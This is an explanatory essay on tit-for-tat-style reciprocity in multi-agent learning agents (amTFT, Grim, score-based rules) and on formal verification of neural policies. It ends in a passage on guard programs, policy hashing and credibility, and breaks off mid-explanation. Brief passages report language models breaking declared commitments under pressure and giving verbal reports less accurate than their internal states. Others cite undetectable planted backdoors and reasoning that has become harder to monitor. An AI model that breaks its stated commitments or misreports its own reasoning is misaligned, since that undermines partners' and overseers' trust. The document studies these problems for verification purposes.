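A short program can also mislead a reader when a neural network makes its most important decisions. The best-known example in deep reinforcement learning is approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed for games like Coins. An amTFT agent cooperates, keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating, and plays selfishly for a while when the total gets too high. These steps are hand-written, but trained networks determine what counts as deviating, how much the partner gained and how long the punishment lasts.

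### How amTFT works

The agent brings two policies from training, a cooperative one that maximises the joint score and a selfish one that maximises its own. In the real game, it follows these steps:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy and a balance, W, of zero.
2. After each move by the partner, it works out what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If the moves match, the partner's gain, D, is zero.
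3. If they differ, D = Q(s, actual move) − Q(s, cooperative move). Here Q is the value estimate for the partner, assuming that both players follow the cooperative policy afterwards.
4. It adds D to W. A move that costs the partner something lowers the balance.
5. If W passes a threshold, T, it calculates k, the number of steps of selfish play that would cost the partner more than α × W. The multiplier α is greater than 1.
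6. It plays the selfish policy for k steps, resets W to zero and goes back to cooperating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose T is 0, α is 2 and δ is 0.9. A partner who defects gets 5 instead of 3, so D is 2 and the punishment has to make the partner lose more than 4 points. The partner loses 2 points, before discounting, in each round of mutual defection. That adds up to 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 over two rounds and 5.42 over three, so the agent defects for three rounds.

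In Coins, the agent has to simulate the game to get these numbers. Suppose T is 2, α is 2, and each step of selfish play lowers the blue player's score by 0.1 points compared with cooperation. Blue gains about 1 point from each red coin it takes, so the third coin brings W to 3. The agent must then make blue lose more than 6 points, which takes just over 60 steps. Blue's steps towards the coins add almost nothing to W, because the simulations assume that blue will go back to cooperating after each move.

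The published pseudocode has an error here. One line calculates k from αW, as the paper's text describes, but the next line uses αT. If α were 1.2, blue would have to lose more than 3.6 points from the punishment in this example under the first line, but only 2.4 under the second. Blue gained 3 points, so under the second line it could still gain overall by defecting. A careful reader can catch this mistake because it is in the written part of the rule, whereas nobody could find a similar mistake in a network by reading its weights.

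### Which parts a person wrote

| Part | What a person wrote | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative policy** | The goal of maximising total points | Every move |
| **Selfish policy** | The goal of maximising its own points | Every move |
| **Partner's gain, D** | The formula | The move to compare with, and both players' moves in the simulations |
| **Balance, W** | The instruction to add up D | The amounts it adds |
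| **Threshold, T** | The number | Nothing |
| **Punishment length, k** | The multiplier α and the condition | How much each step of punishment costs the partner |
| **Return to cooperation** | The instruction to return after k steps | Nothing |

The agent treats its partner as a defector when W is greater than T. Anyone can read T, but W is a sum of estimates that come from trained networks playing both sides of an imagined game. Two agents with identical code but separately trained networks can therefore disagree about whether the same partner defected. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent also needs to know its partner's rewards while it plays.

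Simulation is slow, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a network to predict Q directly. This was difficult because any bias in the predictions accumulates in W, and because the network has to be accurate about moves that cooperative players never make. In Coins, cooperative players don't take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of the behaviour the network most needs to recognise. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a round of training in which the learner mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves. The resulting network could maintain cooperation, though less efficiently than simulation did.

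### Why the more readable rule failed

Grim, which defects permanently after any departure from its own version of cooperative play, is easier to understand than amTFT. In theory, it should also sustain cooperation well. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent punishment makes cooperation worthwhile once δ reaches 1/2, compared with 2/3 for TFT.

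Lerer and Peysakhovich compared the two rules in a tournament, with 1,000 games for each pairing. They measured how well an agent scored against its own kind, and two other things. Safety is the agent's score against a selfish network, minus what a selfish network would have scored in its place. Incentive is what a partner earns by cooperating with the agent, minus what it earns by playing selfishly. The results in Coins were:

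| Agent | Score with its own kind | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperative** | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| **Always selfish** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **amTFT** | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| **Grim** | 2 | 0 | −59 |

A partner facing amTFT earned 65 points by cooperating and 32 by playing selfishly. Against Grim, it earned −56 by cooperating and 3 by playing selfishly. Cooperative partners did as badly against Grim as against a selfish network. amTFT lost some points to selfish partners, partly because it gives them another chance after every punishment.

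Grim failed because cooperative players don't all move alike. If a cooperative partner's move matches Grim's prediction 90 percent of the time, the chance of no mismatch is 35 percent over ten steps and 0.5 percent over 50. An amTFT agent would check whether the unexpected moves benefited the partner. Taking a different but equally short route to the same coin doesn't benefit the partner, so D, the partner's estimated gain, is zero on average.

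A shorter punishment would not have helped Grim much if mismatches were this common. With a mismatch every ten steps and a 20-step punishment after each, the agent would still spend two-thirds of the game punishing a cooperative partner.

The better judgement of amTFT makes its rule harder to read than Grim's. An auditor can check a defection that Grim flags by running the cooperative network once and comparing its move with the partner's. Checking one flagged by amTFT requires repeating a large batch of simulations, and because the answer varies a little each time, the auditor may not get the same result as the agent. A partner choosing its next move would have to run the same simulations in advance, using the agent's networks.

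The evidence from the paper's other game, a version of Atari's Pong, is weaker. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if neither scores. The paper's summary gives amTFT an incentive of 2.5, but its full results show the partner scoring −4 whether it cooperates or not, which would mean an incentive of 0. A separate test by the same researchers, using the same trained networks, gave 2.6.

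### What happens when an estimate is wrong

Small errors matter because the agent adds them up. In the Coins example, T and α are both 2, and punishment lowers blue's score by 0.1 points a step. Blue never takes a red coin, but in half of all steps it makes a different move from the one the agent expects. These moves are just as cooperative, so the true gain from each is zero.

If the agent overestimates each gain by 0.02 points, a fiftieth of a coin's value, W rises by 1 point every 100 steps and passes the threshold after about 200. The agent then has to make blue lose just over 4 points, which takes 41 steps, before the cycle restarts. It spends about a sixth of the game punishing a partner that has done nothing wrong.

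If the agent instead underestimates each gain by 0.02 points, W falls by 1 point every 100 steps. Blue can then take a red coin every 100 steps without W going above 1. The agent loses 2 points each time but never retaliates.

Random errors can trigger punishment by mistake even if they average zero. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, their total after 100 unexpected moves has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100 = 2 points, and W has roughly a 30 percent chance of having passed 2 at some point. Halving the random error would take four times as many simulations. Raising T to 4 would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 4 percent, but blue could then take four red coins before a fifth triggered punishment, and a partner who knew T could plan around it.

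### What the theorem assumes

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove their Theorem 1 for an idealised version of amTFT. Let d* be the most a partner could gain from a single deviation, and suppose that in every state mutual cooperation is worth at least d*/δ more to the partner than mutual selfishness. Then even a partner who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates. While the agent is punishing it, the partner can play selfishly without delaying the return to cooperation. The proof shows that a punishment can always be made long enough to outweigh the gain from one deviation.

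The agents in the tournament don't meet all of the theorem's conditions:

| The theorem assumes | In practice |
|---|---|
| The agent has exact policies and exact values, without noise | Networks approximate the policies, and simulations estimate the values |
| Any gain from deviating triggers punishment | Only a balance above T does |
| Selfish play is the partner's best reply during a punishment | This depends on what training found, and nobody proved it for the trained networks |
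| From every state, losing cooperation costs more than the best single deviation gains | This fails near the end of a fixed-length game, when too few steps remain |
| All cooperative policies work well together and divide the gains in the same way | This is roughly true in Coins but false in many other games |

Stastny and colleagues tested the last assumption in a modified version of Coins. Both players can collect a "cooperation" coin together, but one benefits more from it. They earn the most in total by always doing this. A fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes collect a different coin alone. An amTFT agent that had learned to maximise the total treated some of this behaviour as defection and punished it, even though the partner was acting on a reasonable idea of fairness.

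A simple game from the same paper shows why the two goals conflict. The players can choose payoffs of 4 and 1, which have the higher total, or payoffs of 2 and 2, which are better for the worse-off player. An agent's designer has to choose between goals like these before training, and that choice affects what the agent later treats as defection. The designer writes this choice down, but outside the lines that compare W with T.

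Stastny and colleagues' solution is to give the agent several acceptable goals. The agent checks whether an unexpected move fits one of them before treating the move as defection. This improved cooperation between agents whose lists of goals overlapped, but a stubborn partner could exploit a flexible agent by insisting on its own preferred goal.

### Judging by one's own score

An agent can watch its own rewards instead of judging individual moves. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) designed a rule that cooperates while the agent's total score is high enough and plays selfishly when it isn't. They needed this rule for Fishery, a game in which two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. A player can catch a young fish for 1 point or let it swim across and mature, which makes it worth 3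 points to the other player.

To set the required score, the agent simulates many games between cooperative policies and many in which its partner is selfish. Suppose that after 400 steps, the agent has fewer than 100 points in 10 percent of the cooperative games and averages 20 points against a selfish partner. With the settings in Peysakhovich and Lerer's illustration for Fishery, the required score is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96.

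This rule is easier to read than amTFT. The designers can calculate the required scores in advance, so an owner could publish the whole condition as a list of 1,000 numbers for a 1,000-step game. Networks still choose the agent's moves and helped produce the list, but they have no part in judging the partner once the list is fixed. Anyone who can see the agent's score can tell when it will stop cooperating. A partner can win back cooperation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

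The drawback is that a low score may be bad luck, and a selfish partner may go unnoticed for a long time. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this with a risky version of Pong. When a player scores, the other has a 10 percent chance of losing 20 points, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but a selfish player has a 35 percent chance of scoring ten times before the other player loses any points.

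| Game and rule | Score with its own kind | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Pong, own score** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Ordinary Pong, amTFT** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky Pong, own score** | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Risky Pong, amTFT** | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did slightly better on every measure. In risky Pong, its partners earned 5.7 points more by playing selfishly than by cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer guarantee only that partners do better in the long run by cooperating, and only in games where early events eventually stop mattering. A designer who can wait for the evidence should prefer the simpler rule to amTFT, because partners can understand it and its judgements depend much less on networks.

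### Tit-for-tat with trained eyes

Even plain TFT can depend on a network if the agent has no direct record of what its partner did. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Pong networks, for example, receive only the pixels on the screen. A delivery robot that reciprocates courtesy at a narrow doorway would also need a trained network to decide whether another robot had given way. Its designers could write the response in one line, but that line would act on the network's label rather than on what the other robot did.

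Theorists often assume perfect monitoring in repeated games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that each player then detects every deviation with certainty and can punish without error. Suppose instead that two TFT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each misreads 1 percent of the other's moves at random. The first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. Over a very long game, all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each agent averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. A lower error rate delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

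An auditor who fed the labels "cooperated" and "defected" into either agent's code would find that the code follows TFT perfectly. To predict how the agent will treat a real partner, the auditor also has to test the network that produces the labels.

### Telling a language model to play tit-for-tat

A designer can also write the rule in English and give it to a language model as an instruction. The rule is then easy to read, but its effect in each situation depends on how the model interprets it and whether the model follows it.

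Piche and colleagues prompted Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, with hand-written rules as a comparison for the models they trained. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves labelled A and B, they told the model to play A first and then copy the other player's last move. Its behaviour resembled tit-for-tat. They also tested two games about dividing items, where each player should get the items it values more. The prompt spelled out what to propose when cooperating and when defecting, but the model had to compare values and judge the other player's last proposal. Prompted models didn't cooperate robustly in either game, while most training runs of the same model with Advantage Alignment did much better. A larger model might follow the prompt better, so the result mainly shows that success in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't necessarily carry over to other games.

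In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) gave models playing poker a rule that compares a player's chance of winning with the price of staying in the hand. Including the rule in the prompt didn't reliably bring the models' decisions closer to a reference strategy. This comparison is partly unfair, because a model could follow the prompt and still be marked wrong. The prompt allowed it to "call or raise" with a good hand, but often only a raise matched the reference.

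Wang's other test is more convincing. Models had to write down their estimates, restate the rule and state a decision, so Wang could check whether each decision followed from the model's own numbers. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42 percent chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7 percent. It should have raised under the rule it had just restated, but it called because the hand seemed marginal. Haiku misapplied the rule in 13.9 percent of decisions, and in 6.8 percent when told to apply it mechanically. In a separate run, DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1 percent of decisions, and most of its errors came from poor estimates or close decisions.

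An ordinary program may act on a bad estimate from a network, but it will always treat 0.42 as greater than 0.217. A language model can misjudge the partner, and it can also depart from its own rule after judging the partner correctly. Copying a move is much easier than poker, so the error rates from poker probably don't carry over. But even a 3.1 percent error rate per round would give a 27 percent chance of at least one departure in ten rounds, if errors were independent.

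A model may break a rule even after saying it will follow it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models declared a strong commitment to a policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. Results from one game also may not apply to another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that a Llama model broke its commitments 10 percent of the time in a game about a shared resource and 98 percent of the time in a game called Diners. These were broken commitments rather than misapplied instructions, but either would make it hard for a partner to decide how far to trust the model.

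A model's explanation of why it punished someone may also be unreliable. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models' internal representations of hidden facts about a game were substantially more accurate than their verbal reports. An investigator who relied on those reports could therefore be wrong about what information the model had. If a game has labelled moves, a designer can avoid all these problems by writing TFT in ordinary code. Otherwise, the designer can use the model only to judge the partner's behaviour and let ordinary code choose the response.

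### What an honest description would include

"I punish partners who gain by deviating" is true of every amTFT agent, including the one that spent a sixth of its time punishing an innocent partner. An owner who wants others to rely on a mixed rule should also disclose:

- what goal the designers used to define cooperation, and how it divides the gains;
- which component decides that a partner has defected, and what information it uses;
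- how often that component accuses cooperative partners and how often it misses real defections, with details of the games and partners in the test;
- the values of settings such as T and α, and how long punishments usually last;
- which components the owner can retrain without changing the published text.

The error rates matter most. Designers should measure them with partners that trained separately from the agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did in their tournament, because partners that trained with it may have learned the same habits. The test should include partners who cooperate in unusual ways, since the agent is most likely to punish them by mistake.

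Designers can also measure how much of the judgement is learned. They could keep the written rule fixed, replace its networks with others from separate training runs, and run every version on the same record of play. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 sets of networks for Coins, enough for a useful comparison. If 98 of the 100 versions classified a partner's play as defection, the text and the training method would largely determine the judgement. If only 60 did, the partner would need to know which networks it was facing to predict how its play would be judged.

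## Whether a neural policy can be proved to reciprocate

Measured error rates describe how an agent treated the partners in a test. A mathematical proof could cover every partner, including kinds that nobody thought to test. Formal verification is the search for such a proof. It needs a precisely stated property and a model of the system, which sets out the states the system can be in, where it starts, and which steps lead from one state to another. A program called a model checker then explores everything the model can do. It either confirms that the property holds in every case or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

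### Reciprocity in temporal logic

Engineers often write these properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and X means "in the next round". Let a stand for "the agent defects in this round" and p for "the partner defects in this round". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". Three properties cover most of what people mean by reciprocity:

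| Property | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Never defect first** | p R ¬a | The agent cooperates up to and including the round of the partner's first defection, and forever if there isn't one |
| **Respond within k rounds** | G(p → (Xa ∨ … ∨ Xᵏa)) | After any defection by the partner, the agent defects at least once in the next k rounds |
| **Return within m rounds** | G((¬p ∧ … ∧ Xᵐ⁻¹¬p) → Xᵐ¬a) | Whenever the partner has cooperated for m rounds in a row, the agent cooperates in the next round |

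The R in the first formula is the "release" operator. The more familiar "until" operator would be a mistake here, because "the agent cooperates until the partner defects" is true in this logic only if the partner eventually defects. An agent that cooperated forever with a partner that never defected would fail to satisfy the formula.

We need only two states to check the properties on tit-for-tat (TFT), C for cooperating and D for defecting. The model allows the partner either move, so a proof covers every possible partner.

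| Agent's state | Partner's move | Agent's next state |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cooperates | C |
| C | Defects | D |
| D | Cooperates | C |
| D | Defects | D |

Both rows where the partner defects lead to D, so TFT responds to defection within one round. Both rows where the partner cooperates lead to C, so TFT also returns to cooperation within one round. For the first property, TFT starts in C and leaves it only if the partner defects, so at every point either TFT is in C or the partner has already defected. A statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false is called an invariant, and this one proves the property for games of any length.

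A careless version of the third property would require the agent to cooperate within m rounds of defecting, whatever the partner does. TFT fails this version because a partner that always defects keeps it defecting too. Verification researchers call this kind of counterexample a "lasso" because its path loops back to an earlier state and can repeat forever.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT fails the second property, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It ignores its partner's moves during a punishment, so a partner can defect in the last punishment round without being punished for it. The designer can either treat this as a fault or limit the property to defections against a cooperating agent. Generous tit-for-tat also fails because it sometimes forgives, but a probabilistic version of the logic can express its guarantee. If it forgives one defection in three, it retaliates in the next round with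 probability 2/3.

None of the three properties shows that a partner gains by cooperating. TFT has all of them when δ is 1/2, but its partner would then do better by alternating between defection and cooperation. Checking incentives requires a model that also includes the payoffs. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes PRISM-games, a tool that uses such models and can compute Nash equilibria. The tool works on games that somebody has written out as states, actions and probabilities, and the paper lists neural networks among the remaining challenges.

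### When the memory is a network

Some neural networks are easy to check. If a network uses no randomness and sees only the two moves of the previous round, running it on the four possible pairs of moves shows everything it can do after the first round, however many weights it has. Recurrent networks are harder to check because they carry a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one round to the next as memory, and the hidden state can depend on the whole history of play.

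An agent's memory could be a single number, h, which starts at 0. After each round, the agent halves h and adds 1 if the partner defected. It defects whenever h is above 0.3. After a single defection by the partner, h goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent defects twice and then cooperates again. After a long run of defections, h is close to 2, and the agent defects three more times before cooperating again.

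Since h can take infinitely many values, we can't list the states as we did for TFT, but we can use an invariant. The value of h always stays below 2, because half of a number below 2, plus at most 1, is also below 2. Three cooperative rounds by the partner therefore bring h below 0.25, which proves that the agent returns to cooperation within three rounds. Any defection raises h to at least 1, so the agent responds within one round. Until the partner first defects, h stays at 0, so the agent never defects first.

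Suppose the agent multiplies h by 0.99 each round instead of 0.5. A single defection then triggers 120 rounds of punishment, and a partner who tested the agent for 100 rounds would conclude that it never forgives. That conclusion would be correct if the multiplier were 1. A trained network may have hundreds of numbers in its memory, each affecting the others, and there is no obvious invariant to try.

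"Never defect first" can still be easy to prove in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the weights are public and the network uses no randomness. Only one history contains no defection by the partner, so the checker can run the network against a partner that always cooperates and look for a defection until the hidden state repeats exactly, after which the network can only repeat itself. The state must eventually repeat on a real computer, which stores each number with limited precision, though this might take far too long. The other two properties are harder to prove because they must hold after every sequence of moves by the partner, and the number of possible sequences doubles each round.

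Most verification tools check only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that faces an obstacle and must not choose to move forward, whatever the error in its sensors within a stated range. Checking even this is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step. Reciprocity always involves more than one step, because the agent's move has to depend on what its partner did earlier.

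A checker that treats the hidden state as another input and tests every combination of values within some range might report a defection that no sequence of moves could cause. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many of these combinations can never arise in play. They also prove that calculating exactly how much of the set of feasible hidden states leads to unwanted actions is #P-hard. Such problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one.

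They instead estimate the answer. They train a classifier to recognise hidden states that can occur, sample from those states, and calculate how often the policy misbehaves, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. Applied to reciprocity, this method might show that an agent defects in less than 1 percent of the memories that a cooperative partner could produce. Like a clean record, this result limits the rate of defection but doesn't rule it out. The classifier also learns from histories that arose in training, so it might wrongly classify the memories that an unusual partner would create as impossible.

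### Proofs for small recurrent networks

Exact proofs about networks with memory exist. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a method for checking systems of one or more networks, with or without memory, in an environment that the networks may see only in part. The environment can respond to the same actions in different ways, and the proof has to cover every response. In a study of reciprocity, the unpredictable part of the environment could be the partner. The equations for the networks and the environment must be piecewise linear, meaning made up of straight-line segments, or researchers must approximate them that way. Many common networks meet this condition.

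Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can decide, for every such system, every property that has no time limit, such as never defecting first. This is because a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. Someone could therefore build a network that cooperates while it simulates a program and defects if the program ever stops. Deciding whether this network ever defects first would require deciding whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

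The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular networks, such as the agent with one number in its memory. It also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but a finite memory can still have far too many states to check one by one. A hidden state of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values.

If the property covers a fixed number of steps, a form of bounded model checking always gives an answer. The checker links together one copy of the network for each step and uses a solver to check whether any permitted inputs break the property. The exact version is slow, so Hosseini and colleagues first try a faster method that tracks only the range of values each number could take.

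The faster method's bounds can be too loose. In one of their examples, a tiny recurrent network always outputs 0. The method doesn't account for two numbers inside the network depending on the same inputs, so it can show only that the output is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. If an output above 2 meant defection, the faster method couldn't prove that this network doesn't defect at the third step, but the exact method could.

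The networks in their tests were small:

| Task | Recurrent layers | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balancing a pole on a cart** | One of 16 or 32 units, or two of 16 | The pole stays upright forever | Proved for the two-layer network in under 12 seconds; two of the four checks on the 32-unit network ran out of time |
| **Landing a spacecraft** | Two of 32 units | The craft's tilt stays within a limit at a given step | Step 10 took between 6 and 10 minutes |
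| **Moving to landmarks, with 2 or 4 agents** | Two of 8 units per agent | The first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, or keeps returning to one | Checked for up to 9 steps, with time growing almost exponentially |

The proof that the pole stays upright forever shows that a guarantee with no time limit is sometimes possible for a recurrent network. For the spacecraft, verifying the strictest limit on tilt took 50 seconds at step 5 and 396 seconds at step 10. At that rate of growth, step 100 would take more than 100 billion years, so longer games need either an invariant or a much better method.

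None of these properties concerns reciprocity. Hosseini and colleagues' tool could probably check whether a small recurrent network reciprocates in a short Prisoner's Dilemma, since the partner's move adds only one bit per round. Coins would be much harder because a partner who can move in four directions has about a trillion possible sequences of moves over 20 steps, before counting the places where new coins might appear.

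### Checking a decision tree instead

Another approach is to copy the network's behaviour into a decision tree and verify the tree. VIPER introduced this for single agents in 2018, and MAVIPER extended it to several agents in 2022. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, added the later steps needed to check properties of a team of drones that send each other messages. In their main test, five simulated drones had to capture three targets on a 20 by 20 grid within 200 steps.

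For each drone, the researchers recorded 100,000 of the network's decisions and trained a tree to reproduce them. A tree trained on the network's raw observations agreed with the network 78.2 percent of the time. With 50 features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9 percent. Each tree had about 1,800 yes-or-no questions. Software then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

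The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The chance of a collision during a mission, for example, was 0.3 percent, and the limit was 1 percent. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated missions to see whether the results carried over:

| Property | Tree model | Original networks |
|---|---|---|
| **A collision occurs** | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| **A drone leaves the area** | 2.1% | 1.8% |
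| **Drones keep a safe distance** | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| **The drones capture all three targets** | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The three safety results in this comparison differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the capture rate differs by 4.4 points. Seven of the 18 requirements are classed as cooperation, and they cover things such as whether messages arrive and whether the drones share the work equally. None tests whether a drone returns another's help or punishes another for shirking.

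A proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network, because the two disagree in 2.1 percent of decisions. That is about four disagreements in a mission of 200 steps, and each could lead the drones somewhere the tree would never have taken them. Farooq and Iqbal's formula assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement causes a collision, and gives an upper bound on the chance of a collision of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that this bound is useless, because no probability can exceed 1. For the formula to guarantee that the networks stay under the 1 percent limit, the tree would have to match them in 99.9965 percent of decisions.

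The evidence that safety carries over therefore comes from the simulations. It is reasonable for ordinary missions, since only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. Even the calculation for the trees includes estimates, because PRISM examines two drones at a time and represents the others by statistics from earlier flights. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the total collision risk for seven drones would stay well below 1 percent, but they also calculate that errors in this step alone could add as much as 1.68 percentage points.

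A tree that disagrees with a network on only 2.1 percent of decisions could still be wrong about whether the network reciprocates. Suppose a network plays partners who defect in 2.1 percent of rounds, and the tree trained on its decisions is tit-for-tat (TFT). A network that always cooperates would agree with this tree 97.9 percent of the time, because the two differ only after a defection. A proof that the tree retaliates would be correct even though the network never does. A researcher would have to measure agreement separately for the rounds that follow a defection, and collect many more of those rounds for training.

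The drones' behavior depended little on history, and features that recorded it accounted for less than 5 percent of the trees' splits. A reciprocating agent's behavior depends on history, so a designer would also have to choose which past events to give the tree as features. Making that choice for a game is already much of the work of writing a rule by hand.

The owner could also discard the network and let the tree control the agent. The proof would then apply to the policy that acts, if the model of the game is accurate and the owner really runs the tree.

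### A written rule turned into a network

Researchers have come closest to verifying a network trained on a reciprocal rule in a study of collision avoidance. Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles (RVO) is a hand-written rule from 2008 for robots that share a space. Each robot makes half the velocity change needed to avoid a collision and assumes that the other robot will make the rest. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) trained networks on a million examples to imitate RVO for two robots. The networks copied the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001.

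The check works backwards from a collision. For each pair of robots, it calculates a region that includes every relative position from which the networks could cause a collision in the next step. If the robots are already colliding at every position in that region, robots that start apart can never collide. This is another proof by invariant, and it covers any number of steps.

The networks failed the check. The region also included positions where the robots were still apart, especially with the second robot below and to the right of the first. Simulations from one set of these positions confirmed that the robots could collide. As with the drones, the networks made serious mistakes in some situations despite a small average error. But the imitation may not be the only cause, because the check allowed each robot's measured position to be wrong by as much as the robot's radius. Dong and colleagues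 didn't report how RVO itself would have done under the same conditions.

The check took about 11 seconds, and its result is still useful for a system that fails. While the robots are moving, a much simpler calculation can determine in about 1.4 milliseconds whether a collision is possible in the next step. Dong and colleagues also ran the check on groups of up to ten robots, which took three to five minutes per pair, but those robots followed a different policy and had not been trained to avoid each other.

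RVO is reciprocal only in that both robots are supposed to share the work of avoiding a collision. A robot that follows it doesn't record who gave way last time, and it doesn't give way any less to a robot that never does its half. Even a successful check would have shown only that the networks avoid collisions, not whether they reciprocate in a social dilemma.

### Putting a written guard around the network

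Large language models are far bigger than any network in these studies, so overseers have to look for other kinds of evidence. They can search for hidden exceptions, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a trigger that no efficient test of its answers will find. Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that model reasoning had become harder to monitor.

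A designer can avoid some of these problems by adding a short program that blocks certain actions. Marzari and colleagues describe systems in which the network proposes an action and a separate component changes or rejects it if it is unsafe. They note that one form of this, called shielding, has so far worked mainly in small games with discrete moves. In Coins, which is such a game, the program could count the coins each player has taken from the other and stop the agent from taking one of its partner's coins unless the partner has taken more. When blocked, the agent would make the network's next-best move.

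Both counts start at zero, and the guard prevents the agent's count from rising above its partner's, so the agent never takes the first coin. This proof holds whatever the network has learned or anyone has hidden in it, so an auditor doesn't need to examine the weights.

Guaranteeing a response within k steps is harder, because blocking moves can't make an agent retaliate. The guard would have to take over and steer the agent to one of its partner's coins. The hand-written program would then do all the reciprocating, and the network would only collect coins in between. The designer also has to know which moves the guard should count, and these are much harder to identify in Cleanup than in Coins.

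## Whether the policy inspected is the policy that acts

Reading a rule, testing it or proving properties of it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, because the owner can run a different policy from the one inspected. A guard program, for example, protects nobody if the owner switches it off before the agent acts.

Jesse Clifton called this a "credibility gap" in the Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda on cooperation among advanced AI systems. In his example, two robots can read each other's source code and play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Unless someone verifies that a robot's program controls which button it presses, the program may return "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect".

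For a partner to rely on a policy it has inspected, five things must be true:

1. The owner fixed the policy in advance.
2. The output came from that policy.
3. The policy received true inputs.
4. The output caused the action.
5. Nobody replaced or retrained the policy later.

### Fixing the policy with a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte string, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Ann can therefore publish the hash of her policy before the game, and Ben can hash the file he inspected and check whether the two hashes match.

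A hash works equally well for code and weights. Ten lines of tit-for-tat (TFT) and 64 gigabytes of weights each hash to 32 bytes, and the two hashes are equally hard to forge. Hashing the weights might take a minute, which is negligible for anyone who can run the network.

Ann could still cheat by publishing the hashes of ten policies and later producing whichever one suits her. To prevent this, Ben needs a public log that allows each agent only one current entry. A short rule is also slightly harder to keep secret, because anyone who suspects that it is TFT can hash the standard text and look for a match. If Ann wants to hide her rule for now, she has to add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

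Ann must publish the hash before she sees Ben's test inputs, or she can choose a network that behaves well on exactly those inputs. Ben also has to know that the answers he receives come from the network with that hash, which he can't tell from the hash alone.

### Proving what a network computed

The simplest way to check where an output came from is to run the policy again. With TFT, Ben only has to remember his own last move. With a published network, he needs suitable hardware, and even then his result may differ from Ann's. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results of ordinary network arithmetic depend on the software and the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Such a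 small difference can change which word a language model picks, and so every later word. Ann and Ben can get identical results if they match enough details of their hardware and software.

If Ann wants to keep her weights secret, Ben can't run the network at all. She can instead give him a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In outline, it works like this:

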